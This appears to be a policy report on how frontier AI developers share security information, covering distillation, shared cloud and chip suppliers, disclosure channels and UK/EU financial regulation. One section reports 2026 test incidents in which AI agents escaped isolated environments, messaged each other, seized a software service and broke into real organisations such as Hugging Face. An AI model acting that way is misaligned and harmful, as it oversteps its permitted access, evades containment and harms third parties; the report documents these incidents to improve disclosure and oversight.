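In practice, commercial and safety motives lead to the same exchange. If OpenAI notices a group of accounts collecting its outputs in bulk and tells Anthropic, Anthropic can look for similar accounts and block them, which protects both its revenue and its safeguards. The motives differ on which cases deserve attention. The safety argument is strong for a model that has a capability of concern and that anyone can download. It is weak for a cheap copy that is good at office work, though there are good commercial reasons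 to target one. The safety argument also depends on the copy's developer failing to add adequate safeguards, and some developers will be more careful than others.

The announced plan concerned only Chinese companies, although an American or European company that copied a model's abilities without its safeguards would create the same danger. This suggests that the developers were more concerned about foreign competition or national security than about missing safeguards. The sharing probably does improve safety, but the developers would have had good reason to start it even if it did not.

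It is also unclear how distillation fits the 2025 agreement. It would most naturally count as a threat, if collecting outputs against the terms of service is treated as unauthorised access. But the Forum left distillation out of the May 2026 brief, and Meserole asked the government for guidance on it because competition law may limit what rivals can tell one another about their users. The permitted uses would allow Anthropic to block suspicious accounts after a warning from OpenAI, but not to use the same data to work out which OpenAI customers might be willing to switch.

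### Who told whom after the 2026 test incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the models to break into practice systems and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In OpenAI's most serious case, the models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and another at OpenAI, happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company that had mistakenly left an internet connection open. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

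The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AISI's report, and OpenAI's statement about outside testers (2026).

| Incident | Who noticed | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
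| Anthropic models break into three organisations during Irregular's tests, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July |
| An OpenAI model breaks into a website during Irregular's tests | Irregular, by 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; OpenAI told the public on 4 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models act outside AISI's test, 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and the public on 4 August |

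Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, whose models were responsible for it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, without knowing which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network prompted the investigation that connected that activity to the break-in.

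Investigators made the connection from ordinary indicators. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. If it had the name by 16 July and could have sent it privately to every frontier developer, OpenAI might have recognised it several days sooner. But Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so it had no such channel under the agreement.

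OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network traffic to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of a software service that the tests relied on. They reported the flaw to the service's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

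JFrog heard about its flaw within a day because security teams have an established practice for reporting software flaws to vendors. No similar practice brought the agents' behaviour to the right people, even inside OpenAI. The leaders handling the July problem did not realise that agents in separate tests were exchanging messages, or understand why it mattered. The Forum's agreement would probably have allowed OpenAI to warn its rivals, since model autonomy is one of the listed capabilities of concern, but OpenAI's incident team would first have had to understand the behaviour.

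Two days after OpenAI published its warning in a blog post, Anthropic began its review. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found its three incidents by the following day. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's disclosure leading a rival to discover harm that nobody had detected. Anthropic credits the public post with prompting its search, and neither company lists the Forum among those it notified. The Forum may have passed on further details in private, but the most useful warning of the summer evidently did not require a confidential channel, and it also reached companies outside the Forum.

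The fault at Irregular affected three members of the Forum, and they learned of it at different times. OpenAI dates its notice to 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. Meta's case became public last. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta's chief executive about it, dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the incident after the news site The Information first reported it on 6 August.

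Irregular's spokesperson described the three companies' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether it had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The company later published its findings without a total number of incidents or any dates. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular did not say whether anyone had notified the organisations its tests had harmed, although OpenAI had said that the third parties in its own case had been notified.

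AISI reacted faster. It ended all the test runs within an hour of the first alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that same day. It also worked with GitHub, the software platform the agents had misused, to clean up what they had left behind and warn affected users. But OpenAI learned of its model's part only six days after the alert. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had picked up a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI was running both models, so it could see a connection that neither developer could easily have spotted alone.

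First notices can also be incomplete. Anthropic's July search missed some test runs, and in August, while preparing records for an outside review by METR, it found a fourth break-in dating from January. The affected organisation had gone about seven months without a warning from Anthropic. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to set clearer rules with its outside testers on when they must notify it and how they should escalate problems.

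## The clouds, chips and vendors the developers have in common

Irregular's mistake affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta because all three had hired the company for testing. The developers also share much larger suppliers. Most of them rent computing from one or more of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all the AI chips that American developers use, whichever cloud they choose.

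### Who depends on whom

A chip passes through several companies before a developer can use it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC makes it, and a cloud provider installs thousands of them in a data centre and rents them out. Broadcom often works between design and manufacture, helping companies such as Google turn their own designs into working chips.

The table gives the main suppliers of seven developers in late 2026. It is incomplete because developers do not publish full lists of their vendors.

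| Developer | Source of computing | Chip designs | Chip manufacturer | Other vendors shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Cerebras, TensorWave | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's Trainium, Cerebras, its own chip | TSMC | Broadcom, Cloudflare, Irregular, Mercor |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda | Trainium, Google's TPU, Nvidia, AMD | TSMC | Broadcom, Cloudflare, Irregular, Mercor |
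| Google DeepMind | Google | TPU, Nvidia | TSMC | Broadcom |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus rented capacity | Nvidia, AMD, its own MTIA | TSMC | Broadcom, Irregular, Mercor |
| Microsoft | Its own data centres, plus rented capacity | Nvidia, AMD, its own Maia | TSMC | Nscale, Lambda |
| Amazon | Its own data centres | Trainium, Nvidia | TSMC | — |
| xAI | Its parent SpaceX's data centres | Nvidia | TSMC | — |

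General market figures make the cloud business look fairly competitive. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, when companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. SpaceX, including xAI, had 3%. Anthropic entered the ranking for the first time with 2%, and OpenAI had about 1%, so developers are starting to count as cloud suppliers themselves.

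Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in 2025. That figure covers all types of chips, and TSMC's share of advanced AI processors is higher.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to buy

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing that buyers and sellers have disclosed. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, for $70.9 billion. The tracker is little known, and it counts contracts at face value even where the buyer may spend less. But it counts both developers' contracts the same way, unlike the developers' own announcements.

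The contracts with the largest suppliers are below. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which covers the amended prospectus of 2 November, and from Forlini's account of the October version.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | — |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 |
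| Amazon | $138 billion | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 |
| Google | — | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | — | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | — |

Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, from Google and other providers.

Other published totals are much larger or smaller because they count different things. Anthropic's own figure rose from at most $567 billion in the October prospectus to $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It reached $900.9 billion eight days later. The October filing had left the totals in its table of obligations blank, and the latest figure includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by the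 end of September. The increase therefore does not mean that Anthropic bought over $300 billion of computing in two weeks. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders rely on its suppliers and leaked projections for information. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Bernstein estimates that OpenAI will spend $614 billion under known contracts by 2030, though Yang reported that this assumes every project goes ahead on schedule. The first two figures are plans that OpenAI could cut, and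 only the contracts show which suppliers it has committed to.

### How easily a developer can leave

Anthropic cannot easily leave its three main clouds. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic must pay the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers. If Anthropic moved its most sensitive work off one of these clouds for six months because of a security flaw, it would have to keep paying the old supplier while also paying for the replacement, unless the flaw amounted to a breach.

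The SpaceXAI contracts carry the opposite risk. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, nearly as much as the roughly $3.3 billion a month it spent on computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, could therefore withdraw a very large part of Anthropic's computing within three months.

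Suppliers also help to pay for the capacity they sell. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion, while Broadcom provides as much as $42 billion to cover rent on equipment it leases to the company. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so a long disruption at Amazon could delay both the capacity and some of the funding. These investors have limited formal power over Anthropic. Amazon may own no more than 12% of the company and Google no more than 14.99%, unless they waive the caps. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

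The suppliers also depend on the developers. OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's $300 billion in AIStockWire's count. Bernstein thinks such contracts pose little short-term risk to the large clouds, but is more worried about specialist providers that rely on expensive borrowing. CoreWeave spent $5.7 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026, according to Bao and Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If a specialist provider ran out of money, its customers could lose computing as they would in an outage, with more warning but a slower recovery.

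### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares, to measure how far a market depends on a few suppliers. Suppose a developer buys 50% of its computing from one cloud, 30% from a second and 20% from a third. The index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, here about 2.6. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so adding a fourth cloud for 2% of the developer's work barely changes the result.

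Synergy's shares for the whole cloud market give a concentration index of about 0.14, equivalent to roughly seven equal suppliers. The developers' purchases are much more concentrated. OpenAI's contracts in the table give an index of about 0.32, equivalent to about three equal suppliers. The TensorWave deal, for 457 megawatts over six years, will not change that figure much, because OpenAI's contracts with Oracle cover 6,000 megawatts.

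Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts give a concentration index of 0.28, equivalent to 3.6 suppliers of equal size. If the SpaceXAI contracts ended early, the other three would give 0.38, the same as in the invented example. These figures are rough because they treat a dollar due in 2035 the same as a dollar due next month. Anthropic's figure also leaves out Nscale, Lambda and the company's equipment leases, so it somewhat overstates the concentration.

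The answer also depends on what counts as a supplier. Anthropic has between three and four suppliers when they are grouped by cloud, but only one when they are grouped by chip manufacturer, which puts the index at 1, its highest possible value. Grouping by chip manufacturer gives the same result for OpenAI and every other developer in the first table.

### Where a second supplier helps

A second cloud protects a developer when the first one's operator makes a mistake. If Amazon's network fails, Anthropic can answer customers from Google's data centres, provided it has already prepared its models to run there. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the software that moves work between chips and clouds took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reported. A smaller developer that rents from two clouds may still be unable to switch between them quickly.

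Using two clouds does not protect a developer from a flaw in a chip that both clouds use. The capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI runs on Nvidia chips, and so does much of what Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out. Anthropic uses four chip designs, so it is much less exposed to such a flaw than xAI, which relies on Nvidia.

Chips designed in-house reduce dependence on Nvidia, but they create ties to other companies. OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeno, in partnership with Broadcom. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in its 2027 financial year. It also helps Google with its TPUs and leases equipment to Anthropic. Three of the strongest developers have therefore moved some of their work from Nvidia to Broadcom, another supplier they share.

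Anthropic has begun to arrange its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Anthropic will lease the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years. This should reduce what its rivals can see of its operations, but it will not change who makes the chips.

None of these measures protects against a long stoppage at TSMC, which has most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a blockade could halt them. A stoppage would affect developers more slowly than a cloud outage, because chips already in data centres would keep running and the shortage of new machines would build up over months. A manufacturing defect that appeared only after a year of use would be more urgent, because it could already be in several companies' machines.

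Switching also requires spare capacity, which is scarce. According to Bao and Zhang, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week. If their outages are independent, the chance that all five have one in the same week is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, which is about once in 190 million years.

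Engineers who study the safety of power stations and aircraft rarely accept such a calculation, because backup systems often share a power supply, a software version or a maintenance crew. One simple correction is the beta-factor model. It divides each firm's chance of failure, *p*, into two parts. A fraction, β (beta), comes from a cause that disables every firm at once. The rest comes from causes that affect each firm separately. For *n* firms, the chance that all fail together is approximately:

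βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and β at 20%, the first term is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%. The second is about three in a hundred billion, which is small enough to ignore. All five firms would fail together about once in ten years, twenty million times as often as under independence. The 1% and 20% are illustrative, and nobody has published measured values for frontier developers.

The formula also shows which precautions are worthwhile. Adding a sixth or a tenth developer makes almost no difference, because it leaves the first term unchanged. Halving β, for example by moving some firms to another chip design, halves the risk. The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every developer, whereas a fault in one cloud might stop two developers and only slow a third. Estimating β properly would require knowing which developers run which systems on which machines, and the companies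 keep most of this confidential.

### Outages and attacks

Several large outages in 2025 exposed dependencies of this kind.

| Outage | Duration | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | More than 7 hours | Some OpenAI customers could not log in |
| Amazon's Northern Virginia region, 19–20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | Many internet services failed, but Anthropic's Claude stayed available |
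| Microsoft Azure, 29–30 October 2025 | More than 8 hours | Microsoft's own Copilot assistant failed for some users |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Nearly 6 hours, with the worst in the first 3 | ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | Claude failed for some users |

All five incidents began with a company's own software or settings and involved no attacker. In October, two automated processes at Amazon interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of an important database service. Other Amazon services relied on that database, so the fault spread, and some stayed down long after engineers had restored the address. Claude kept working, in part because Anthropic uses several clouds.

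Running Claude on three clouds did not help in November. Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic to websites, had distributed a settings file that was too large for its own software to handle. Customers could not reach Claude even if its servers were working. ChatGPT also relied on Cloudflare, so both services went down together, although the two rivals have different investors, models and main clouds, and neither uses Cloudflare to train or run its models.

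A developer can depend on a cloud provider indirectly, through another vendor. During Google's outage in June, some Cloudflare products also failed because Cloudflare stored essential data with Google. A developer that used Cloudflare but avoided Google Cloud could still have had problems, and its own list of vendors would not have shown the cause.

In early March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a further strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. That design assumes that accidents happen in one place at a time, but an attacker can hit several. Repairing buildings takes much longer than correcting a settings file, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. A company can move a website fairly quickly, but it would struggle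 to move a large training run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place.

### Flaws in AI hardware and its software

The invented flaw that Alder found, a chip's failure to clear its memory, resembles a real one. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, a weakness in graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read data that another had left in a small area of the chip's memory. The researchers used this weakness to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. They did not find it in Nvidia's chips, so a developer with both AMD and Nvidia machines could have moved sensitive work to the Nvidia ones.

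Most AI data centres also run Nvidia's software. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a serious flaw in part of it, the Nvidia Container Toolkit. Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one machine and keep each in a "container", a sealed environment that should prevent it from accessing the others. The toolkit gives containers access to the machine's graphics processors. Wiz showed that a customer could use a container with three lines of malicious instructions to take control of the whole machine, and then read or alter other customers' data and models.

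Nvidia released a corrected version, so this was easier to deal with than a flaw in the silicon, but each cloud provider still had to install it. A developer renting from four clouds would have had to check with each provider whether the machines it rented were safe, and it could not install the correction itself on services that the providers manage.

### Intrusions through shared vendors

Smaller vendors that supply no computing can also expose several developers at once. In August 2025 thieves stole access credentials from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy records from hundreds of companies' customer databases. Google and Cloudflare were among the victims. That November, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for software developers. The data included names and email addresses but no passwords or conversations. OpenAI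 stopped using Mixpanel.

The Mercor case was potentially more serious for the developers. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor. A contractor of this kind can hold material that shows what several rivals are trying to teach their next models, so a single break-in may expose information about all of them.

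The intrusion at Anthropic reported in October 2026 also came through third-party software, though there the intruders were security researchers.

Intrusions at vendors are probably more common than attacks on a developer's main computing systems. The known ones have mostly exposed business records, and not all of them threaten model weights. But a customer list helps an attacker write a convincing email to the right engineer, and stolen credentials may give access to a more important system. A developer that knows only that a rival has lost some customer records cannot tell which of these risks it faces.

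### Six developers, fewer than two independent witnesses

Common suppliers also affect how much a sharing centre can learn from its members. Suppose six developers each report how often one kind of attack succeeds against them, and the centre averages the results. If all six rent the same chips from the same clouds, their reports will tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, if a cloud provider blocks most of the attacks without telling its customers, every member will underestimate how active the attackers are.

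Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when the observations are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. If every pair of observers has the same correlation, then *n* of them carry as much information about the average as this number of independent observers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, six observers are equivalent to 6 divided by 3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones. At 0.1, the same six would count as four. At 0.5, even a thousand members would count as slightly less than two, so recruiting more developers with the same suppliers would soon stop improving the centre's estimates. A developer with different chips and clouds would add more, even if it were much smaller.

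The formula applies to estimates, such as how common an attack is, and understates how much a larger group helps in noticing something new. If six security teams watch identical machines, one may still catch an intruder that the other five miss. Once one team finds a real flaw, the similarity between the machines is useful, because the other teams' machines very probably have the same flaw.

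## How warnings pass between suppliers and developers

When one developer finds a flaw in a chip that its rivals also use, the rivals will usually hear about it from the chip maker or their cloud provider, if they hear at all. Suppliers designed their several ways of warning customers for businesses in general, not for a few AI companies that depend on the same machines.

| Route | What triggers it | Who hears | How soon | What is usually missing |
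|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract notice | A breach that affects the customer's data | That customer | "Without undue delay" in Amazon's clause | Flaws that nobody has exploited |
| Status page | A widespread fault | Anyone | Often within an hour | The cause, and most security problems |
| Private briefing | A fault that affects a large customer | Customers the supplier chooses | When the supplier decides | Other customers' experience |
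| Security bulletin | A fix is ready | Anyone | Often months after the first report | Which clouds have installed the fix |
| Coordinated disclosure | Someone reports a flaw privately | The maker, then selected customers | Before publication | Any warning to everyone else |

### Contract notices

Law Insider's *Common use of Security Incident Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from data processing agreements with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS must notify the customer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a security incident, and take reasonable steps to limit the damage. The clause does not set a deadline in hours.

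Companies sign data processing agreements mainly to comply with privacy law, which protects personal data. Model weights are not personal data, so a developer whose weights leaked might have to rely on other terms. In its standard customer agreement, AWS promises to "implement reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. That clause covers precautions but does not require AWS to warn anyone about a flaw.

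Cloud providers can offer more specific notice terms. AWS has an addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service for European customers. If an authority demands a customer's content and forbids AWS to tell the customer, the addendum requires AWS to use all legally valid efforts to have the ban lifted. A developer could ask for equally detailed terms on hardware flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enough to negotiate their own contracts, which may already include such terms, but they do not publish those contracts.

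### Status pages and private briefings

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a public status page and a private dashboard that lists the faults affecting a customer's own account. These work well for ordinary outages but can fail in the worst ones. Google posted its first public notice of its June 2025 outage about an hour late because the outage had also disabled its status system.

The first notice of an outage seldom gives a cause because engineers may not know it yet. Microsoft aims to publish a preliminary review of a major outage within about three days and a final one within 14. Providers rarely use status pages for security problems, since a public notice could help an attacker.

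Large customers also have named contacts at the cloud provider, who can brief them by phone or in a shared chat. A briefing can include far more detail than a public page, but the supplier chooses whom to brief. Two developers with the same problem may hear different accounts of it, and neither will know what the other was told.

### Bulletins and embargoes

Chip makers publish security bulletins that describe a flaw, rate its severity and list the affected versions. They normally wait until they have a fix, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw first. For example, Wiz showed Nvidia a container flaw in May 2025, and Nvidia published its bulletin in July.

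During those two months the finder and the maker followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they agree on a publication date. Until then the details are under embargo, meaning nobody who knows them may pass them on. However, the maker may share them early with selected customers, usually those that need time to update many machines.

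Suppliers' choice of which customers to warn early can be contentious. In June 2017 researchers told chip makers about Spectre, a processor flaw that could let one program read another's memory, and they reported a related flaw, Meltdown, soon afterwards. When both became public in January 2018, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already been preparing their clouds, but many smaller cloud companies had not been warned. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team in advance either.

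A frontier developer that rents its chips could miss early warnings about flaws in them. Chip makers tend to give early notice to whoever can install the fix, which on rented machines is the cloud provider. If Nvidia warned the large clouds about a flaw, staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft might know weeks before anyone at Anthropic, and the embargo would stop them from telling their customer. Meta runs much of its own hardware, so it has a better claim to early notice.

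Several developers may build the same open-source software into their systems. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, has set up a newer initiative called Akrites to coordinate fixes and disclosure for critical open-source programs. Akrites has a shared response team and a standard disclosure process, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). It would not normally handle a flaw in chip firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip, because most such firmware is proprietary.

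### Why the supplier often knows first

A cloud provider can compare many more machines than any one customer can. Suppose that 1% of machines fail in a normal week and a new flaw raises this to 1.1%. A developer with 2,000 machines normally sees about 20 failures a week, and the flaw adds two. Chance alone typically moves the total by four or five (the square root of 20), so the developer will not notice the flaw.

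A cloud provider with 50,000 of the same machines would see 50 extra failures, against a normal variation of about 22, and might begin to suspect something. A chip maker with records from a million machines would see 1,000 extra, against a variation of 100, and could hardly miss it. The strength of the signal is:

√n × e / √b

Here *n* is the number of machines, *e* is the extra failure rate and *b* is the normal one. With a hundred times as many machines, the signal is ten times as strong. The rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the company is counting the right kind of failure.

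A cloud provider may see an attacker use one account to probe several customers' machines, while each customer sees a single odd connection and ignores it.

The developer is better placed than the cloud provider to notice a fault that triggers no error report. A damaged chip can return wrong answers while the provider's monitoring shows a healthy machine. The only sign of trouble is then strange training results, which the developer sees.

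### What a developer reveals when it asks for help

To investigate, the cloud provider's engineers will want to know which machines the job used, when it started, what software it ran and what it was doing when the trouble began. They may also ask for a memory dump, a copy of everything in the machine's memory, which could include parts of the model's weights.

The provider already knows how many chips the customer rents, but a request for help can reveal what the customer is using them for. The amount of calculation in a training run is roughly:

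number of chips × peak speed × fraction of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a request reveals that one run uses 50,000 chips for 90 days, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival could use that figure to estimate how capable the new model will be, and the schedule to guess when it will launch. The rival could also use the 40% to judge how efficiently the developer's software runs.

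A supplier that is also an investor could learn of a delay before other shareholders do. Amazon releases some of its funding as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones, so Anthropic might hesitate to tell Amazon's engineers that a large group of machines is producing bad results. Anthropic has warned shareholders about what its cloud suppliers may learn from ordinary business, and that warning applies even more strongly in this case.

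A cloud provider has reason not to pass support requests to its own model developers, because it would probably lose many other customers if they found out. But an outside developer cannot easily check whether its requests are being shared, and it may protect itself by sending less information. The safest thing to send is a small test program that triggers the fault on meaningless data. Writing one can take days, however, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, so a small program cannot reproduce them.

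### A firmware flaw, hour by hour

Suppose that Alder rents a machine and finds that someone has altered the firmware on its accelerator. A previous customer exploited a flaw to make the change, which remained when the machine passed to Alder. Birch and Cedar rent the same model of chip from two other clouds. The times below are invented for a case in which everyone works quickly and in good faith.

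| Time | Private contracts only | Joint channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Alder sees that the firmware's fingerprint differs from the official one | The same |
| Hour 2 | Alder sends its cloud provider an urgent request for help | Alder also sends the fingerprint to the chip maker and to every cloud provider and developer in the channel |
| Hour 8 | The provider asks for job records; Alder's lawyers refuse because the provider trains a rival model | Birch finds nothing; Cedar finds the same firmware on three machines and stops using them |
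| Hour 24 | Alder sends a test program instead, and the provider reproduces the fault | The chip maker confirms the flaw and recommends a setting that blocks further changes |
| Hour 36 | The provider tells the chip maker | All three providers have applied the setting |
| Hour 72 | The chip maker warns the other large clouds under embargo, without Alder's fingerprint, which is confidential | Cedar is checking whether the intruder copied anything |
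| Day 7 | Cedar's provider blocks further changes but may not tell Cedar why | The chip maker is testing a permanent fix |
| Day 30 | The chip maker publishes the fix and instructions for checking machines; Cedar finds the altered firmware | The chip maker publishes the fix |

The permanent fix arrives on the same day in both versions, because a joint channel does not help engineers write firmware much faster. With the channel, though, Cedar discovers the intruder after eight hours instead of 30 days. In the first version, nobody breaks a contract. Alder protects its secrets, its provider protects Alder's confidential information, and the chip maker observes the embargo, but the fingerprint does not reach Cedar.

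A joint channel also has drawbacks. If Alder had misread the fingerprint, several companies could have stopped using healthy machines. More recipients also make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two and 12% with thirteen.

Alder could reduce the second risk by splitting the warning in two. Everyone would get the fingerprint, which lets them search their machines but contains no instructions for altering the firmware. Only the chip maker and the cloud providers would get the test program.

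### How finance handles shared suppliers

Banks also depend on a few cloud providers, and financial regulators in the UK and the European Union now oversee some of those providers directly. The UK calls them "critical third parties" because many regulated firms depend on them.

The UK government announced its first four designations of critical third parties in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), and they took effect on 13 July. Five more companies followed on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The EU's three financial supervisory authorities had published their own list a year earlier, in ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025). They are due to update it annually, and it still had 19 entries when the law firm Linklaters wrote about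 the first UK designations.

| Regime | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| UK, July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| UK, November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| EU, November 2025 | Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, Fidelity National Information Services, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services |

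Both lists include the four clouds from which most frontier developers rent but omit Nvidia, TSMC, CoreWeave and Cloudflare. The EU published its list on 18 November 2025, the same day as Cloudflare's longest outage. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) noted that this global outage showed how much depends on suppliers outside the EU's list.

#### The UK duties

The Bank of England (2024) wrote detailed rules on what a designated supplier must tell its customers. The rules cover incidents that seriously disrupt a systemic service, meaning one whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. They also cover incidents at the supplier that seriously harm, or may harm, data and other assets belonging to the financial firms that use such a service.

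The supplier must send three kinds of report, both to the regulators and to the affected firms:

- **An initial report**, as soon as is practicable, describes what has happened, which services and places it affects, what the supplier is doing, how long recovery should take and whom to contact.
- **Intermediate reports** follow any significant change, including the end of the incident.
- **A final report**, within a reasonable time afterwards, covers the root causes, the repairs and the likelihood of a recurrence.

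The initial report need only contain what the supplier knows at the time, including the cause if known. This avoids the problem the Frontier Model Forum warned about, where a deadline arrives before anyone understands the incident. But the phrase "as soon as is practicable" leaves the supplier room to delay.

Only the regulators receive the names of all the affected firms, so they can see how far the damage extends without the supplier telling one bank about another's troubles.

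Suppliers also have duties between incidents. Within a year of designation, they must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service, and rehearse an incident with a representative sample of customers. They must share the results of their tests with the firms that use those services. Microsoft, for example, must run its first rehearsal with financial customers by July 2027.

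#### The EU duties

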